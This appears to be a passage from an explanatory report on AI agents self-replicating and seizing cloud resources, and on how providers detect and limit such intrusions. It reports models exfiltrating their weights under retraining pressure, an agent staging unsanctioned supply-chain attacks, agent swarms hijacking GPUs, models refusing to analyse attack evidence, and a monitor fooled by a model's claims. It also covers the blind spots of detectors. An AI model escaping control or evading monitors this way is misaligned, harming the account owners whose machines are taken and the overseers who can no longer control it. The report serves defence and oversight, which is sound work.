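Some owners would surely notice the bill, so leaving it out of a test exaggerates how long an agent could hold captured GPUs. The omission matters much less for an agent that needs only a small server for its control program. Leaving out the bill also makes renting look easier, since an agent that can buy a server once may be unable to pay for it the next month.

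The short duration also biases the results in both directions. Palisade counted a copy as soon as it answered requests, even if it would have crashed the next day. On a real machine, a copy would have to survive restarts, updates and password changes. But an agent with weeks to work could recover from mistakes that end a laboratory run. Many of the Qwen models' failures occurred because transfers timed out or the agent filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. More time or a better control program might fix both problems.

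The experiments may also understate what agents can do because Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune the control programs for particular models. Nor did their agents have hundreds of other agents sharing passwords and working methods with them, as the agents in the July intrusion did.

Testing models with safeguards switched off overstates the danger from an ordinary customer's agent, which would face filters and might refuse. It overstates the danger from a developer's own tests much less, because OpenAI had turned off similar filters before the July intrusion. Anyone can remove the safety training from an open-weight model, and refusals were unreliable even with that training intact. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the first attempts but none of the 114 attempts at the next stage.

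### Ability and inclination

Palisade and AISI told the models to break in, so their results show what models can do when asked but give little evidence of how often a model would try it unprompted. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no model attempt to replicate itself spontaneously. The experiments in which models did try usually involved strong pressure. In one that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group.

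AISI's 2025 finding now looks rather dated as a guide to how models behave in general. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such an attack gives access to other people's machines by planting malicious code in software they install, though it is not self-replication. Nobody had told the model to use this method.

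Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

An AI company already runs its model on its own machines, so an agent inside the company would not need to steal a server or copy its weights to outside hardware. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them robust against efforts to shut them down. METR expected the deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It could read the agents' raw reasoning, but the companies could redact what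 they had shared and could leave the study without an announcement.

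## What cloud providers can monitor

In most tests of self-replication, nobody was monitoring the machines. A cloud provider can always monitor its customers' activity, because it needs records of that activity to run the service and bill them. These records can point to a hijacked account without anyone at the provider reading the customer's files. But lawful customers leave similar records, and lawful accounts vastly outnumber hijacked ones.

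### Records the provider already has

The control plane logs each request to create, change or delete resources, along with the account that made it, the address it came from and the time. After an account takeover, this log may show someone adding users, widening permissions or ordering a kind of machine the account has never used. These entries don't prove a takeover, because a company moving its website to a new region makes similar changes within a few hours, usually with a script.

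The log also shows where each credential is used. If an office in Leeds has used a key for two years and requests with that key suddenly start coming from a hosting company abroad, someone may have stolen the key, or the office may have hired a contractor. Credential use can also reveal lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised system to others connected to it. One sign is a workload that starts using several credentials for the first time, though an administrator's maintenance script may do the same.

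Network flow records list which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents. A cryptocurrency miner regularly exchanges small messages with its pool. Alibaba's first warning about ROME came from firewall alerts about suspicious traffic. An intruder looking for more systems to enter may contact machines that the hijacked one has never contacted before, though backup and monitoring systems also contact many machines. A provider may also log domain-name lookups, which show the names of the sites a machine tries to reach.

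Records of processor, memory and GPU use are most helpful for detecting cryptocurrency mining, although heavy load alone is weak evidence. *SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking research, notes that online games and rendering can resemble mining in both processor and network records. Billing data reflects the same use as charges, but it arrives later, and an online shop's bill may jump during a sale. Neither type of record helps much in detecting lateral movement, since logging in to another machine takes almost no computing power.

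### GuardDuty and Google's scanner

Amazon's monitoring service, GuardDuty, relies mainly on such records. According to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, it starts with records of control-plane requests, network flows and domain-name lookups. It compares addresses and domain names with lists of known malicious ones, and it builds a profile of normal behaviour to find activity unusual for the account. After extracting the details it needs, it discards its copies of the logs.

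GuardDuty also combines events, because one odd event rarely proves much. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (December 2025) announced that the service could link signals from virtual machines and containers over longer periods and report them as a single attack. GuardDuty used this method to raise its most serious alert about the mining campaign that had begun a month earlier. AWS calls its detection of that campaign "highly effective" but gives no error rates for it. For containers, the combined alert requires an optional monitoring program that goes beyond the three basic records by recording what runs inside the containers.

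Google Cloud scans virtual machines from outside, using a scanner built into the hypervisor, the layer of software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. The scanner reads a running machine's memory and looks for patterns typical of known mining programs and for signs of tampering with the core of the operating system. It also makes temporary copies of disks and searches them for known malware. Because the scanner runs outside the virtual machine, the customer doesn't have to install anything, and malware inside the machine can't easily interfere with the scan.

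This scanner does read customers' data, though it is automated and Google Cloud says it analyses only what it needs to detect threats. It is well suited to finding miners because they tend to run well-known programs that few companies have a reason to run on a cloud server. An agent's control program would be harder to classify, as would the software for running an open-weight model, which many customers use lawfully.

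### Measured error rates

Academic researchers have measured how often systems like these are right. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on 123 real samples of mining malware for Linux servers. The detector watches the requests programs make to the operating system, first to pick out suspicious machines and then to find the program responsible. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for mining in the traffic between a university's network and the internet. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) searched for lateral movement in 15 months of logins between machines at Dropbox.

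| Study | What the detector examined | What it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Activity on virtual machines (first stage) | 95% of records from infected machines | 2.4% of records from clean machines |
| Xi and colleagues | Network traffic in a prepared test | 98.9% of mining samples | 0.1% of ordinary samples |
| Ho and colleagues | Logins between a company's machines | 94.5% of attacks | 0.12% of logins, about 9 a day |

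These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study counted something different. They also depend on how realistic the test was.

Park and colleagues showed that processor use alone is a poor way to detect miners, because some miners used no more of the processor than a busy web server did. They rebuilt an earlier detector that relied on processor use, and it caught only 74% of the activity from one family of miners and 68% from another. Their own system caught 92% and 98%, and used an average of only 0.06% of each machine's processor.

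But the researchers trained their first stage on the early part of each recording and tested it on the last part. The detector was therefore tested on the same miners it was trained on, and it might do worse on a new one. The recordings were also half clean and half infected, whereas nearly all machines in a real cloud are clean.

Xi and colleagues' system behaved differently during ten months on live traffic than it had in prepared tests. After one update, the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary traffic in testing, but the share of live traffic that set off an alarm rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. The update was still worthwhile because the system found three times as many mining addresses. Two older systems did far worse, raising alarms on more than 30% of the samples when the researchers added traffic from the university's network.

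The researchers added a second check to make the number of alarms manageable. It sets aside addresses that most visitors use harmlessly, then watches the remaining addresses and contacts them to see whether they respond like a mining pool. The check removed over 99.3% of the false alarms and left about 100 suspicious addresses a day.

The system found 105 mining pools before the university's commercial security products did. Those products took another five days on average to detect a pool, or nineteen if the mining traffic was encrypted, and they missed 13 of the pools entirely. However, the comparison is one-sided, because when a commercial product found a pool first, it blocked the connection and left the new system nothing to detect.

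*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar second check and reports a false-alarm rate below 5%. It compares this with an industry average of about 30%, not with another approach tested on the same network.

The best evidence on lateral movement comes from Dropbox. Ho and colleagues reasoned that an intruder usually moves through a network to reach something the first victim couldn't open. Their system links logins into paths and looks for those where someone switches to another person's credentials and then reaches a machine they couldn't access before. This works much better than treating every unusual login as suspicious. An older detector raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks.

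Of the 327 attacks in the test, 326 were simulations that the researchers inserted into the records, and a team of professional testers carried out the other. Over the 13-month evaluation, the system raised 3,560 false alarms. Many came from administrators doing their jobs, such as running a script with powerful credentials to set up a laptop for a new owner.

Dropbox had these login records because it owned the machines. A cloud provider can see that two of a tenant's virtual machines exchanged data, but the flow record doesn't identify which employee's account logged in. The tenant therefore has much of the evidence of lateral movement.

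### A million tenants

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if intrusions are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this result from probability theory to computer security. People tend to overlook it because they focus on the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are.

Suppose a provider has a million tenants and intruders have compromised 100 of them. A detector catches 99% of the compromised tenants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces

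100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts

and

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes 1,683 hours, or about 210 eight-hour days. If the detector runs daily with the same error rate, it produces almost 300,000 false alerts a month.

Suppose the provider adds a second signal that is independent of the first and has the same error rates, and acts only when both are present. This keeps 99% of the first signal's true alerts but only 1% of its false ones. The table also shows the effect of a third signal.

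| Independent signals required | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

With two signals, an analyst could check every alert in 33 hours.

Two signals are independent if being wrong about a tenant on one doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. High processor use and a high bill are far from independent, since a film studio rendering a scene would set off both. If half of the innocent tenants flagged by the first signal also set off the second, about 5,000 false alerts would remain, and only 2% of all alerts would be true. A login from an unfamiliar country and a connection to a known mining pool make a better pair, because innocent customers seldom have a single reason for both.

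Axelsson's example was a small network that logged a million events a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that at that point nobody would bother to respond. Hopper's false alarm rate of 0.12% is slightly higher than one in 1,000, but it is workable at Dropbox because the researchers first filtered the records down to a few thousand logins a day. At a million logins a day, the same rate would produce 1,200 false alarms.

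### What is different about agents

Agents act quickly, but so do ordinary scripts. Speed can help a provider tell a program from a person, but it is much less useful for telling a hostile program from a lawful one. Google Cloud advises companies to rely more on automatic defences, partly because intruders now exploit new software flaws so quickly.

An agent can also try many approaches at once, which makes its activity easier to notice but harder to understand. The security company Elastic warns that attacks by agents cause a surge in alerts. Each failed attempt may leave a trace, but an analyst with thousands of traces still has to work out which attempts succeeded.

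Hugging Face traced the July 2026 intrusion to a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Short-lived machines are hard to monitor with a detector that learns what is normal, because a machine that exists for five minutes has no history to compare against. It may also be gone before anyone can examine it. The provider still has a record of who ordered it, so comparing accounts over time may work better than comparing individual machines.

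The measured rates for lateral movement may not apply to agents. Ho and colleagues designed their system for intruders who log in by hand and explicitly excluded malicious software that spreads by itself. They also removed routine automation from the records before looking for attacks. About 30 repeated patterns, such as one server regularly copying files to another, accounted for more than 16 million of roughly 19.5 million logins. These patterns were easy to recognize because they hardly changed. A company's agents might do different work every day, which would make their logins harder to filter out.

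Lawful agents are probably the hardest problem, because they can behave just like an agent using a stolen key. Either might read the documentation, try several commands that fail, start a few test machines and delete them an hour later. If lawful agents pushed the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the imaginary provider would get 49,995 false alerts instead of 9,999, with the same 99 true ones.

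Hugging Face's staff noticed habits that seemed more typical of an agent than of a human intruder. According to Elastic, the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilled steps with pointless commands. Elastic recommends using such clues only alongside other evidence. Lawful agents make silly mistakes too, so these clues suggest that an agent is at work but don't show whether anyone authorized it.

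Providers can make lawful agents easier to recognize by giving them their own identities. AWS advises customers not to let agents use employees' credentials, because no one can then tell from the logs whether a person or an agent acted. AWS also runs servers through which agents can use its cloud. It says these servers automatically label every request they pass on, so customers can set different rules for agents and people.

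Labelling directly identifies only the agents that use the labelled route, but it may also help expose others. If a company's own agents never use employees' accounts, an employee's account that suddenly makes requests all night is much more suspicious.

### AI-assisted triage

Providers could also use AI to sort the alerts. Hugging Face uncovered the July intrusion this way, but that is one case, described by the company that built the system, and nobody has reported how well the same team would have done without AI.

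Such sorting could save analysts a lot of time. If a model read the 10,098 alerts from the single detector, dismissed 95% of the false ones and kept 95% of the true ones, analysts would have 94 true alerts and 500 false ones left to check. That would take 99 hours instead of 1,683. Reading 100,000 tokens per alert at GLM's official price of $1.12 per million would cost about $1,130, plus the cost of the model's output.

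However, the model would also dismiss five compromised tenants, and perhaps nobody would look at them again. Its errors may be systematic too, because it may accept the same excuses as the agent it is judging. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's claim that nothing was real, and the model that helped the outside investigators of the July intrusion often took the agents' point of view. A triage model with this tendency is a poor second signal, even if it handles other alerts well.

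Commercial models may refuse to analyse evidence from an attack, as some did for Hugging Face. A company that wants to be sure of having AI help may therefore need to prepare a model on its own machines beforehand, which Hugging Face now recommends. This also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the company. But it takes suitable hardware and staff who know how to run the model, and a small cloud customer may have neither.

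Someone must also act on what the monitoring detects. The July intrusion spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes, on any day of the week.

### What the provider cannot see

Some customers encrypt their data so that the provider can't read it. Google Cloud rents out machines whose memory is encrypted while they run, and its scanner can't examine these machines or disks encrypted with keys the customer controls. A hospital may have good reasons to choose these options, and a provider that banned them to catch more cryptocurrency miners would require every customer to trust it with more data.

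Encryption is less of an obstacle to monitoring through flow records, because these records don't depend on the contents of a connection. It still slowed detection in Xi and colleagues' study, where 17.6% of the mining connections were encrypted. The commercial products took almost four times as long to find the pools that used encryption.

The tenant's choices also limit what a provider's service can monitor. Customers have to switch GuardDuty on and, after a free trial, pay for it. AWS notes that some network settings leave it without one of its three basic records. A provider may therefore hold a log that would expose an intruder but that neither it nor the customer is analysing. This is more likely because customers are responsible for looking after their own accounts. A small business may not know that GuardDuty exists, while a large bank may have a team that reviews its findings every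 morning.

### Limiting the damage in advance

A provider doesn't have to catch an intruder to limit the harm. If an account's quota allows ten GPUs at $3 an hour, a thief who has it from Friday evening to Monday morning, 60 hours, can run up a bill of

10 × $3 × 60 = $1,800.

With a quota of 1,000 GPUs, the bill could reach $180,000. Low quotas inconvenience honest customers who suddenly need more machines, and they hardly affect an agent that needs only one small server. But they work at any hour and don't require the provider to judge whether a customer is suspicious.

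Safe default settings also protect customers without the provider having to detect attacks. If a new database accepts no connections from the internet until its owner allows them, a customer who forgets about security is still fairly safe. Google credits its stricter defaults with part of the recent fall in simple break-ins. Customers who want to make something public have to do some extra work.

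AWS recommends temporary credentials in place of permanent keys. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a published file the next day. In one of Mandiant's cases, by contrast, the intruder got in with keys that had probably leaked three years earlier. Temporary credentials help less while an intruder controls the workload that receives the new ones. AWS also recommends a second login step for every user and permissions that cover only what each user needs, which limits what an intruder can do with a stolen credential.

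### When to suspend an account

Suspending an account can stop an intruder at once, but it also cuts off the customer. An online shop wrongly suspended for a day may lose that day's sales. Even when the account was hijacked, suspending it hurts the victim, who uses the same account as the intruder.

A simple calculation shows when suspension is likely to do more good than harm. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account is really compromised, *L* the loss that suspending a compromised account prevents, and *C* the harm of suspending an innocent customer. On average, suspension is worthwhile if

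*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

In the imaginary cloud, alerts based on one signal flag 101 innocent tenants for every compromised one, so *L* must be more than 101 times *C*. With two independent signals, *L* only has to be slightly larger than *C*.

Suppose that suspending a compromised account prevents a $30,000 loss, roughly what one victim described by Sysdig lost in three hours, and that suspending an innocent customer's account costs that customer $1,000. Suspending accounts on one signal would prevent $2.97 million in losses but cost innocent customers about $10 million. Requiring two signals would prevent $2.94 million in losses and cost innocent customers only $100,000. The second signal is worth requiring because it spares 9,899 innocent customers and misses only one more compromised account.

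These averages leave out harm that a refund can't repair. A clinic that loses access to its appointment system may have to turn patients away, and a small company may lose its biggest customer. A false alarm also harms different people from those who benefit when an intruder is caught. A provider that suspends accounts readily should at least give customers a quick way to reach a person who can restore service.

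*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait before responding to a signal, as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive, but it also gives a thief time to run up charges. Waiting suits a suspicious login better than an account that has just ordered hundreds of GPUs.

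Providers can also take smaller steps, such as stopping an account from ordering new machines, cancelling one credential or isolating a single virtual machine while the rest of the customer's service continues. These measures do less harm to an innocent customer, so a provider can justify them on weaker evidence. Park and colleagues' system is similarly cautious. Before it shuts down a suspected miner, it looks for further evidence, such as signs that the program has arranged to reinstall itself. Of the 123 samples they tested, 40 did this, so removing the program alone would not have been enough in those cases.

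Google's programme for customers with undetected cryptocurrency miners addresses the opposite error, a missed detection. Google covers part of the cost when it misses a miner, which gives it a reason to improve its detection. But only customers who buy a premium security service qualify, so the programme does little for the least protected ones.

### Reports and shared alerts

An outsider can sometimes see an attack that the provider can't. A company whose website is under attack knows which cloud address the traffic comes from, while the provider may see only a customer making ordinary connections. The company can send the provider an abuse report. Hugging Face did something similar when it asked Modal to remove the agents from the sandbox. The provider still has to check such reports, because the sender may have the wrong address or a grudge against the customer.

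Amazon's discovery of similar attacks in many customers' accounts shows the value of monitoring many accounts together. But Amazon couldn't look into accounts at Google or Microsoft in the same way, and an intruder may use several providers. In the July intrusion, the companies took a week to match their separate evidence. Providers could shorten such delays by sharing details of stolen credentials and the addresses behind an attack, though they would have to avoid revealing customers' private data.

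Shared lists of malicious addresses can be slow to include new ones. Xi and colleagues looked up the mining addresses their system found on VirusTotal, which collects findings from many security companies. VirusTotal had already linked 28.4% of the addresses to mining when the system found them, and it linked another 33.3% later. It still had no sign of mining for the remaining 38.3% when the researchers submitted their paper. One part of VirusTotal had marked 24 of the addresses as clean, but the researchers found that half of these had links to mining.

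The researchers followed the domain names behind the addresses and built a list about 69% longer than the one they had observed on their own network. Other organizations could have used that list to block mining pools before any of their machines contacted one.

Lists like this are useful against mining because thousands of hijacked machines may connect to the same pool. They would be less useful against an agent that took over one server and connected only to ordinary websites. A provider might instead warn others about a stolen key, or tell the company that runs the agent's model, since that company can stop running it.

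Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a customer's address and five others copy the entry, the customer may lose service at all six. A reviewer could then mistake the six listings for independent signals.
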